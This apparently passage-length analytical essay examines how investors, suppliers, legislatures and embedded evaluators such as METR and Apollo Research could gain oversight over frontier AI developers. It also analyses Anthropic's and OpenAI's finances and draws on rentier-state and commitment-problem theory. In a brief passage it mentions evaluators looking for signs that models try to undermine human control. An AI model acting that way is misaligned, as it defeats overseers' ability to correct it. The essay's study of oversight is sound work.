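Funds have begun to ask companies how they oversee AI and its use. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, has published expectations for responsible AI since 2023, including that company boards should understand and oversee it. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the fund backed a call for Google's parent, Alphabet, to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. The call came from a coalition of investors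 managing $1.15 trillion. But Alphabet's founders control just over half of the votes, so they can defeat any resolution they oppose.

Microsoft has no controlling founder, so its votes better reflect what investors want. In 2025 more than 26 per cent of votes supported a proposal for a report on whether the company does enough to prevent customers, including armed forces, from using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. Another proposal, about data centres in Saudi Arabia and other countries with poor human-rights records, received over 27 per cent. Both figures come from *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which campaigns for the first proposal. Shareholders will vote on a new version of that proposal on 8 December 2026. Its 56 sponsors, led by an order of Catholic nuns, hold more than $300 million of Microsoft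 shares, up from $80 million a year earlier but still a tiny part of the company.

Support has sometimes been higher. In 2024 about 37 per cent of votes at Apple favoured a report on its use of AI. Investor Advocates for Social Justice quote a campaigner who says that 56 per cent of Palantir's non-insider investors backed an assessment of the data company's effects on human rights. Palantir's founders can control just under half of all votes, so 56 per cent of the rest would be less than a third of the total.

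Shareholders at other companies have rejected AI proposals. Walmart's investors voted down one on how AI affects workers' well-being (Reuters, *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report*, 2026). Shopify's shareholders rejected a responsible AI proposal that the board had called a "solution in search of a problem" (McLauchlan, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*, 2026).

Most of these proposals ask for a report, so even a win would bring shareholders only information. American companies can usually ignore the result, because most such votes are advisory. None of the proposals at Microsoft, Alphabet or Palantir asked for a say over which models a developer trains or releases. Investors may soon find it harder to make proposals at all. Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission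 is moving to end federal oversight of shareholder proposals. Microsoft has agreed to keep allowing them through 2027.

### What each could do alone

Rosenbacke and colleagues try to avoid having to get everyone to act together by asking each party to start with something it can do by itself. They put three questions to anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? A good answer must include a named person, a date, a number, and a power to stop. Someone must have used or tested that power, or the organisation must admit that nobody has.

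| Party | What it could do without waiting for others |
|---|---|
| AI laboratories | Publish who can stop training or release, and how long models take to build and to check |
| Governments and armed forces | Refuse to buy from suppliers that do not answer the questions |
| Legislatures | Attach the questions to the money they vote for defence programmes |
| Investors | Question every company they own, publish which ones answered, and vote accordingly |

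A laboratory could publish its answers without revealing how its models work or promising to slow down, so it would give little away to competitors. Next, Rosenbacke and colleagues want contracts that let an outside supervisor stop specified acts. Investment funds, insurers and cloud companies would require this supervision in return for investment, insurance or computing. The stops would take effect only once a set number of laboratories had signed, so that early signers would not fall behind. The authors accept that contracts would not bind a laboratory that refused to cooperate, and that lasting oversight would need a law.

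The plan shows what outsiders could demand but gives them few new reasons to demand it. Its main argument to investors is that a fund manager who ignores a publicly identified risk may later be held accountable for it. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions like these.

The comparison between Parliament and investors who refuse to provide money works only when a company is raising new money. Whether a fund buys Anthropic shares from another investor doesn't change how much money Anthropic has. Anthropic raised so much in November 2026 that an investor's refusal to provide new money would now have little effect on it. OpenAI was still seeking private funding that month, so an investor there had a better chance of setting conditions, unless others offered the same money without them.

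### Legislatures and allied governments

Legislatures often attach public conditions to government funding. When the US Congress offered subsidies to chipmakers in 2022, it barred recipients from greatly expanding advanced production in China for ten years. The Commerce Department also asked companies that wanted more than $150 million to provide childcare for workers and share unexpectedly high profits. Large chipmakers accepted these terms. A legislature could offer tax breaks or faster permits to data centres whose main users let independent inspectors test their models, and it could write those terms in public.

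A later government may prefer different terms. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to turn most of Intel's remaining subsidies into a stake of about 10 per cent in the company. It dropped the profit-sharing terms, took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Intel badly needed money and customers, so the government could probably have asked for more influence, but it may have held back to reassure Intel's other shareholders.

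Several governments acting together could ask for more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how they might offer chips in exchange for oversight. A developer could gather large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepted rules such as a risk assessment before training. The riskiest models might eventually need regulators' approval before release. An international agency would check that each country enforced the rules, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Countries that did not comply could not import the best chips.

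The supply chain is concentrated enough to make this plausible. Belfield notes that each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The plan would spread control more widely than one country's export licences do, because the agency would check governments as well as companies.

Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. The plan would be much less effective if developers learned to train leading models with far less compute. It also relies on American leadership. It built partly on President Biden's order requiring developers to report very large training runs to the government, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The United States has since used its influence over the chip supply mostly to deny chips to Chinese firms.

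### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, similar to that of its employees, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. These evaluators would have more access than any supplier or investor is known to have asked for on safety grounds.

Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and that METR will publish its results. Six METR staff have workspace and equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require them to remove some sensitive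 information.

Anthropic has already used that right to redact, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the removal, so readers at least know that they cannot check much of the reasoning.

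On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, an interpretability company that studies the inner workings of models. The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not "employee-like". Its staff will spend six weeks with a handful of models and selected safety tests. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves which of them take part, although it does not pay Transluce.

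Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a serious gap, because models can do harm before release, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, which can halt a release under the terms agreed with the attorneys general, so the committee could act on a worrying finding even if the public never saw it.

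Apollo Research has somewhat more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the pilot's publication terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

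Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read its internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

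None of these evaluators can stop an AI company from acting. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a bank supervisor has independent funding, increasingly severe measures it can take, and ultimately the power to halt a bank's activities. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR's willingness to publicise Anthropic's redactions suggests that it can still embarrass the company.

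No investor or supplier has publicly claimed credit for the evaluators. The government's part is harder to judge. On 29 September, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a way for the companies to police themselves. Amodei and Altman had made their promises more than two weeks earlier, so the accord did not prompt them. It may have helped turn those promises into agreements, since OpenAI presented its programme as a way of meeting the accord.

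Mowshowitz thinks nobody was forcing OpenAI to act. Nobody had threatened to withhold funding or chips. But the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public, and AI firms' own researchers were speaking out. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic days before Amodei's promise and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The companies may also have wanted to prevent stricter laws. These pressures probably did more to bring in the evaluators than the firms' dependence on investors and suppliers.

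## Whether revenue of their own frees AI firms

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026. A company growing that fast may soon need much less from investors, so outsiders who want a say over its models may have only a few years to ask for one. Two theories, both drawn largely from the history of oil and mining, predict that such leverage weakens over time. One concerns suppliers who have already built what they promised, and the other concerns rulers whose income doesn't come from taxpayers.

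### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, described the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A mining company's bargaining position is strongest before it digs. The host government lacks the money and skill to extract its ore, so it offers low taxes. Once the mine is running, the government asks for higher taxes, because the company can't move the mine, everyone knows that the ore exists, and local engineers are learning to do the work.

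Suppose a mine costs $1 billion to build and then earns $200 million a year, after running costs, for ten years. Ignoring interest, the company will not build it unless it expects to keep more than $1 billion of the $2 billion total. But once the mine is built, closing it would not recover the $1 billion. The company would rather keep $20 million a year than close the mine, so the government could take the other $180 million each year.

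Saudi Arabia's oil followed this course over about 50 years. In 1933 King Ibn Saud was short of money, partly because the Depression had reduced the number of pilgrims to Mecca. He gave Standard Oil of California a 60-year concession in return for £35,000 in gold, most of it a loan, and a promise of royalties. The company found oil in commercial quantities in 1938. In 1950 the Saudi government won half the profits, and between 1973 and 1980 it took over the whole operation.

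A company can keep its leverage if the host country keeps needing something new from it. Stephen Kobrin found in *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (1987) that manufacturers did not generally lose bargaining power the way mining companies had, especially where technology was changing quickly.

In AI, the data-centre builder resembles the mining company and the developer resembles the host. Oracle said in November 2026 that it had raised all the money it needed to fulfil its OpenAI contract (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Oracle's best chance to ask for a say over OpenAI's models was before it committed that money.

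Smaller suppliers have staked even more on AI developers relative to their revenue. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put the commitments to Nscale, a young data-centre company, at 3,133 times its annual revenue. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, while investors had expected about $70 billion. CoreWeave's shares fell 8 per cent that day and Oracle's fell 6 per cent. The gap arose because investors had scaled OpenAI's figure up to match the way Anthropic counts revenue, not because OpenAI had lost sales.

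But a data centre is easier to put to another use than a mine. While compute is scarce, Oracle could rent the machines it runs for OpenAI to someone else, so it has lost much of its leverage only if other customers would pay far less. Chips also age quickly. Cloud companies typically write off servers over about five or six years, while a copper mine can run for decades. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier must therefore keep going back to its suppliers for new machines, much as the host countries in Kobrin's study kept going back to manufacturers.

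A developer also can't rewrite the law, as a host government can. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. Anthropic can leave its large deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach, but not because it has found a cheaper offer. OpenAI has disclosed few of its cancellation terms, so its suppliers may be better or worse protected than Anthropic's.

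SpaceX has kept more bargaining power because it can soon end its agreement with Anthropic at short notice. Cape Fear Advisors noted in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that the agreement is worth $1.25 billion a month and runs to May 2029. Vernon's argument hardly applies to TSMC and ASML, because they have not built anything that only one developer can use.

Under Vernon's theory, governments that host data centres gain leverage over time, because a developer or its landlord can't move a finished building to another state. A local council that could get only a modest payment before construction might later raise taxes or electricity charges, though it would probably be asking for money again.

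### Rulers who do not need taxpayers

The economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran in 1970, used the term rentier state for a country whose government regularly receives large payments from abroad, such as oil revenue. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi added that only a small part of the population helps produce this income and that most of it goes straight to the government. The ruler of such a state can pay soldiers and build hospitals without asking taxpayers for money, so taxpayers have nothing to withhold. Ibn Saud needed an oil company's gold in 1933, but his sons could rule without the company or a parliament.

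Michael Ross tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after Ross allowed for differences such as income. He estimated that oil lowered the score of a country as reliant on it as Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy. He also found some support for the ideas that oil governments use low taxes and generous spending to keep their people content, and that they spend more on their armed forces.

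Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that comparing countries is misleading, because many oil producers might have been autocracies anyway. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. They instead followed 168 countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and asked whether a country became less democratic as its resource income rose. They found that it generally did not, and some of their results linked rising resource income to more democracy.

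Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to make democratisation less likely only around 1980. Until governments took over the foreign oil companies in the 1970s, much of the profit went abroad. Andersen and Ross found the effect when they looked separately at the later years in Haber and Menaldo's data. If they are right, rulers gained the independence that rentier theory describes only after Vernon's bargain had turned in their favour.

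Oil has not made Norway less democratic, so the safest reading is that resource income helps existing autocrats avoid sharing power. Krishnarajan's finding that such income helped autocrats survive economic crises is consistent with this. Revenue might similarly help an AI firm keep whatever form of control it has when the money arrives, whether that is a founder's majority or a safety committee with real powers.

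Income from AI models is less secure than income from oil, because much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 of them spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 spent more than $10 million. These customers can hurt Anthropic by leaving together, but they have no shared organisation to make other demands for them, so they have a much smaller chance of being heard than an investor who put in $10 billion had.

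### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the oil comparison to whole societies in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. They argue that governments and companies have looked after people partly because they needed people's work. Educated, healthy workers pay more tax and earn their employers more profit, and they can strike. If AI does most work better and more cheaply than people, whoever controls it will have an income that doesn't depend on them, and so less reason to invest in them or listen to them. They expect companies first to stop hiring junior staff and then to replace more senior ones.

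They don't think this outcome is inevitable. They want to spread the ownership and use of AI widely, and to strengthen democratic institutions before people lose their economic importance. Norway is again the encouraging example, because it was a stable democracy before it had oil.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most do no paid work, but politicians in democracies still court them because they vote. The argument is therefore most worrying for countries where people have influence only through their work, and for companies, where customers and staff have no vote.

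An AI firm's own engineers may be the first to lose leverage. OpenAI's staff were able to force Sam Altman's return in 2023 because the company could not run without them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the core of its business plan is AI that improves AI. The better that works, the less damage a mass resignation would do. Chipmakers and electricity companies would gain leverage, because a firm that replaces people with AI needs more machines to run it. The intelligence curse would move leverage from people to the owners of scarce equipment, at least until AI could also run most of the supply chain.

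### Anthropic's accounts

According to Kahn, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. It was close to breaking even on its operations throughout the spring and summer.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

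Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding that charge and employees' share-based pay, it had an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion.

Anthropic's net losses look far worse, at $80.7 billion for the first half and $23.3 billion for the third quarter. Most of this is an accounting effect, because Anthropic had issued notes that holders could convert into shares, and the rising value of those notes counts as a cost. Mowshowitz puts its first-half cash flow at plus $3.9 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had access to $146.6 billion at the end of September, including an unused credit line.

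Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half on compute to serve its customers, compared with $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research. It could probably make a large profit for a while by selling its existing models and training no new ones, but its customers would gradually leave as competitors improved. Its revenue therefore already makes it independent enough to sell today's AI, but not yet to develop frontier models.

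Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $750 billion to $900 billion, largely because its first prospectus, filed on 26 October, left the total blank. Kahn and a colleague at Fortune found at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion. The first amendment to the prospectus, on 2 November, gave the official total as $895.4 billion.

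The official total is higher because it covers almost everything Anthropic has agreed to buy or lease, including deals signed after September and leases that have not started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of it is for agreements that Anthropic may be able to end or that depend on conditions it must meet first. The total excludes another $150–175 billion in likely payments because those contracts set no fixed amount. On 10 November, another amendment raised the official total slightly, to $900.9 billion.

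### Can the revenue cover the bill?

As a rough guide to the burden, $750 billion spread evenly over ten years is $75 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion, which would cover 90 per cent of that annual bill and leave nothing for salaries.

The actual payments are uneven. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The table counts the first year's payments as part of the $451.6 billion, which is an assumption.

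| Period | Total due | Average per year | Share that $67.8 billion a year would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion | 96% |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion | 58% |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion | 226% |

The heaviest payments come between late 2027 and 2030. If Anthropic ever needs its investors' or suppliers' patience, it will probably be then.

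Even so, it had $131 billion on hand and expected about $117 billion more from its November share sales, for a total of $248 billion. If its revenue stopped growing and its costs other than compute came to $20 billion a year, it would have $47.8 billion a year left for compute. It would fall short by $23 billion in the first year and by about $69 billion a year after that, and its cash would last until almost exactly the end of 2030.

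If Anthropic's revenue doubled, it would cover both the commitments and the $20 billion in an average year before 2031. Revenue grew 47 per cent in the third quarter, and two more quarters like that would be enough to double it. Anthropic will want more compute than it has ordered, and the example leaves out taxes and the contracts with no fixed amount. But investors hoping it will soon run out of money would need its growth to stop or its costs to jump.

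### OpenAI still needs other people's money

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development, and had $13 billion in revenue (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose almost 50 per cent from the previous quarter to $10 billion, but it made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). That quarter it spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $2.60 in 2025.

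Comparing the two companies' revenue slightly favors Anthropic, because it counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of its partner sales. This accounting difference is too small to explain the gap between their losses.

In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment, less than the software company Salesforce. But it had promised to buy about $665 billion of goods and services, mostly compute. It looks debt-free on paper because accounting rules did not require it to record these commitments as debt (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*). The commitments are about 13 times its annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion in September. Anthropic's official total of commitments is also about 13 times its annualised revenue.

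OpenAI's own forecasts show that it expects to need a lot of outside money. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI raised its projected compute bill by $256 billion between February and July. The July presentation projected that the company would spend $278 billion more cash than it brought in, a smaller shortfall than it had projected earlier. The $122 billion funding round it closed in 2026 would cover less than half of that $278 billion.

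So investors should still have leverage over OpenAI, and some observers expected them to use it by now. IFR's *OpenAI faces financial crunch point* (January 2026) cited bankers' estimates of a $20 billion shortfall that year and about $130 billion over the next two years. OpenAI said the estimates were wrong. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations guessed that the company would "squeak through" 2026 and "hit the wall" in 2027. OpenAI then raised several times the predicted shortfall, so its need for money did not give any one investor much leverage. Mallaby's guess about 2027 could still be right.

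### What revenue changes

Revenue reduces a developer's financial dependence even before it covers every cost, because investors compete to fund a growing business. Anthropic kept raising money when its sales grew rapidly, and used its record public offering to grow faster than its own income allowed.

An AI firm that could fund itself would be in roughly Google's position. Google has paid for its AI mostly from advertising and its other businesses, and has never had to give outside investors a say over its models in return for funding. It still depends on others physically and legally.

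Physical dependence tends to grow with revenue, since each new customer needs computing power. In Anthropic's third quarter, demand exceeded the capacity it had ordered in advance, and the cost of short-term compute helped cut its adjusted profit margin from 19 to 15 per cent. It responded by locking in more capacity years ahead, including dedicated data centres. A rich developer can also pay for its own chip designs, but that shifts its dependence towards the foundry that makes the chips.

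An AI firm's sales can grow faster than its compute. The cost of serving Anthropic's customers rose by 135 per cent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while revenue rose by about 1,300 per cent. Most of the company's need for compute came from research, where it can always use more.

Revenue does not reduce an AI firm's legal dependence on governments. The Commerce Department suspended Fable and Mythos in a quarter when Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 per cent. Growth also makes such an order more expensive for the firm. An order that stopped all of Anthropic's sales would have cost it about $15 million a day in the third quarter of 2025 and about $186 million a day a year later. But the company also has far more cash to pay lawyers or wait out a dispute, so it might still be better able to resist.

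Governments may grow more reluctant to use their power over a developer as it grows. After November 2026, shutting down Anthropic's products would hurt public shareholders as well as the businesses that rely on Claude. Oil states have had similar protection, because countries that need their oil hesitate to impose sanctions.

### Training better models with less compute

A developer could reduce its physical dependence by doing more with the same machines. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match this year's model with about a sixth of the compute next year and a thirty-sixth the year after.

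Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in capability. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each.

For a company of Anthropic's size, 10²⁶ operations is a small amount of computing. An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second, and training might achieve 40 per cent of that. Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s in December 2025. If it had used all of that capacity to train one model, it could have done 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days.

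Nearly all of its compute must therefore go to other things, such as serving customers and running experiments to find better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer that finds a way to train a model with a sixth of the compute will probably run more experiments or train a bigger model rather than give up machines. OpenAI's computers drew nearly ten times as much power at the end of 2025 as two years earlier, even though algorithms improved throughout that period. Anthropic has signed contracts running to 2045, which suggests it doesn't expect to need less compute soon.

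Efficiency matters more to the terms a developer could accept after a dispute. If a supplier cut off half of a developer's machines, and the developer's algorithms became six times as efficient in a year, it could rebuild its current models on the remaining machines. It would fall behind rivals with full supplies, but it would not collapse. The supplier's threat is therefore serious mainly because of competition. If every developer lost half its compute, none would fall behind the others, so each would have less reason to make concessions.

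Training that needs less compute also weakens controls that depend on counting chips. A data centre just below the November 2026 export rule's threshold would have about 760 H100s. At the same 40 per cent utilisation, it would need more than ten years to do 10²⁶ operations. After two years of sixfold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, it could train an equally capable model in about three and a half months. However, its operators would need to know the better algorithms, which developers often keep secret. The leading models would also have improved by then, so chokepoints may still help control the most advanced models after they have stopped controlling models a year or two behind.

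### If demand falls

Rulers who rely on oil revenue become dependent on others again when the price drops. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and Algeria's government, which relied heavily on oil and gas, cut spending. Riots followed in October 1988, and a new constitution ended one-party rule the next year. Saudi Arabia had larger reserves relative to its population and got through the same slump without offering elections.

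An AI firm could face a similar shock because its costs are much more certain than its sales. In June 2026 Anthropic's customers were under contract to buy only about $10.8 billion of future services, roughly 1 per cent of what Anthropic has since promised its suppliers. Price competition has already begun, and lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

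Dario Amodei told a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its compute around a pessimistic forecast, with only about a one-in-ten chance that demand falls below it. But Anthropic made most of its largest commitments after that, and forecasts for a new industry can be badly wrong. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, with the same $20 billion of other costs, the cash would run out around the middle of 2029 instead of lasting to the end of 2030. OpenAI, which loses money even while it is growing, would probably be in trouble much sooner.

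Creditors would then have the legal power to demand changes in return for more time, but the same slump would weaken their commercial position. Oracle could not easily find another tenant if every AI firm was cutting back, and a supplier that forced its customer into bankruptcy might get even less. Under American bankruptcy law, a company can drop unwanted contracts with a court's approval, leaving the supplier to claim damages that may never be paid in full.

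WeWork had much the same mismatch as Anthropic. It took long leases on offices and rented desks to customers who could leave quickly. It filed for bankruptcy in November 2023, and by the time it emerged the following June it had cut its future rent by more than $12 billion. Most of its landlords either accepted lower rents or took their buildings back. A company connected with the property-software firm Yardi put in new money and took control.

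A failing AI developer would also need new funding, and a cloud company that bought it would add the developer's models to its own. If no private buyer came forward, the government might step in, as it did when General Motors failed in 2009. The US Treasury provided about $50 billion, took roughly 61 per cent of the new company and chose many of its directors. A government that rescued an AI developer on those terms could write independent inspections or an outside veto into the deal, and the developer would have very little bargaining power.

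## Whether concessions outlast the dependence that produced them

An outsider who won a say over Anthropic's models when its compute bills were highest could expect the company to want that say back once the bills shrank. Economists call this a commitment problem. A promise is hard to believe if whoever makes it will later have both the power and a motive to break it.

### Why people with brief power ask for institutions

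*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that European elites gave poorer people the vote because a promise of money would not have outlasted the threat of revolution. In its model, a rich minority sets the taxes, and the poor majority can threaten a revolution only in some years. A revolution always succeeds and leaves the rich with nothing. The rich can try to prevent one by handing over money that year or by extending the vote. The poor know that the money will stop when the threat passes, whereas the vote will let them set taxes in later years too, so they may revolt unless they get the vote.

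Britain fits this account fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister, told Parliament in 1831 that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The Reform Act of 1832 gave Britain an electorate of only 813,000 and left about 23 million people without the vote, but further acts extended it in 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, though the First World War must explain part of the increase. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and rivalry within the elite probably also helped widen the vote.

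The model also predicts that people who can often threaten a revolution are less likely to get the vote, because they can trust the rich to keep paying under the threat of another revolt. Germany had Europe's largest socialist party in the late nineteenth century, and its rulers introduced a welfare state without giving up control. In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2018), Dower, Finkel, Gehlbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in Russia, where peasants got fewer seats in the new local assemblies of the 1860s in places where they had rebelled more often. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson have corrected the formal proposition behind this prediction, which makes the Russian evidence particularly useful.

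If the rich could make a binding promise to keep paying, they would never need to share power. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) showed this with a simpler model when it awarded Acemoglu and Robinson a share of the economics prize. AI firms differ from nineteenth-century elites because courts will enforce many of their promises. A cloud provider that wanted 30 days of outside testing before each release could put that in a contract. It would need a share of control only for decisions that nobody can specify in advance, such as whether a kind of system that doesn't exist yet is too dangerous to train.

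### What brief leverage can buy

Suppose a cloud provider could cost a developer 30 this year by refusing to supply it, but nothing in later years, when other providers will have spare machines. Sharing control would cost the developer 10 a year. The developer would accept a binding deal of one or two years, break even on a three-year deal, and refuse a ten-year deal, which would cost it 100.

The developer would agree to a non-binding promise of any length, because it could pay 10 this year and drop the promise next year. So the provider should give little weight to a voluntary commitment that supposedly lasts for decades.

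To get a binding ten-year deal, the provider could ask for something that costs the developer only 3 a year, such as the right to inspect the developer's safety tests. The conditions the attorneys general placed on OpenAI fit this pattern, since they last indefinitely but mostly preserve a check the company already had.

A revolution is a far greater threat, because the rich can lose everything by refusing. The table shows how the longest acceptable deal changes with the cost of refusal. It ignores interest and assumes the whole company is worth 1,000.

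| What the developer loses by refusing | Longest deal if control costs 10 a year | Longest deal if control costs 3 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30, this year only | 3 years | 10 years |
| 30 a year for three years | 9 years | 30 years |
| 30, plus a 7 per cent chance of losing the company | 10 years | 33 years |
| The whole company | 100 years | More than 300 years |

Few outsiders could threaten a loss as large as those in the last two rows. A government might if it could lawfully ban all of a developer's sales for a long time, and so might the only lender willing to rescue a bankrupt developer. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 covered only two of Anthropic's models, for 18 days.

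A provider has less need of a binding deal if it expects to regain its leverage often. If a developer concedes only under threat, a provider with a 90 per cent chance of being able to repeat its threat in each later year can expect about nine years of compliance over a decade. With a 10 per cent chance, it can expect about two. The provider therefore most needs a binding deal when its leverage is brief, which is also when the developer will give up the least for one.

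Outsiders have to make believable promises too. A government might win a veto over dangerous models and later use it to demand favours. A developer that foresaw this would expect to lose far more than 10 a year by sharing control. South Africa's negotiators dealt with a similar fear by giving civil servants assurances about their jobs and pensions. A developer would probably accept a veto more readily if it covered only listed dangers and allowed an appeal to a court.

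### How institutions come undone

In their 2000 model, Acemoglu and Robinson assumed that nobody could take the vote away once it was granted. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), they dropped that assumption and let the rich stage a coup. Britain never reversed its reforms, but in Argentina, where universal male suffrage took effect in 1912, the army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. France introduced universal male suffrage after its 1848 revolution, but a new law took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power the following year.

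The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that democracies tend to last because people build parties and unions around them, which they would lose in a coup. It reports that all 27 countries classed as democracies in 1920 were democracies in 2020. But democracy was interrupted for long periods in some of them, as in Germany under Nazi rule. If the explanation is right, a safety committee will be harder to abolish once insurers, customers and regulators rely on its decisions.

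A developer could also keep such a committee but make it ineffective. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) describes "captured democracy", in which an elite offsets its loss of formal power with informal power. After the American Civil War, for example, Southern landowners used violence, debt and restrictions on voting to keep control over former slaves who had gained the vote. A developer could lobby for friendly committee members or give the committee too little information to object.

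### Charters and golden shares

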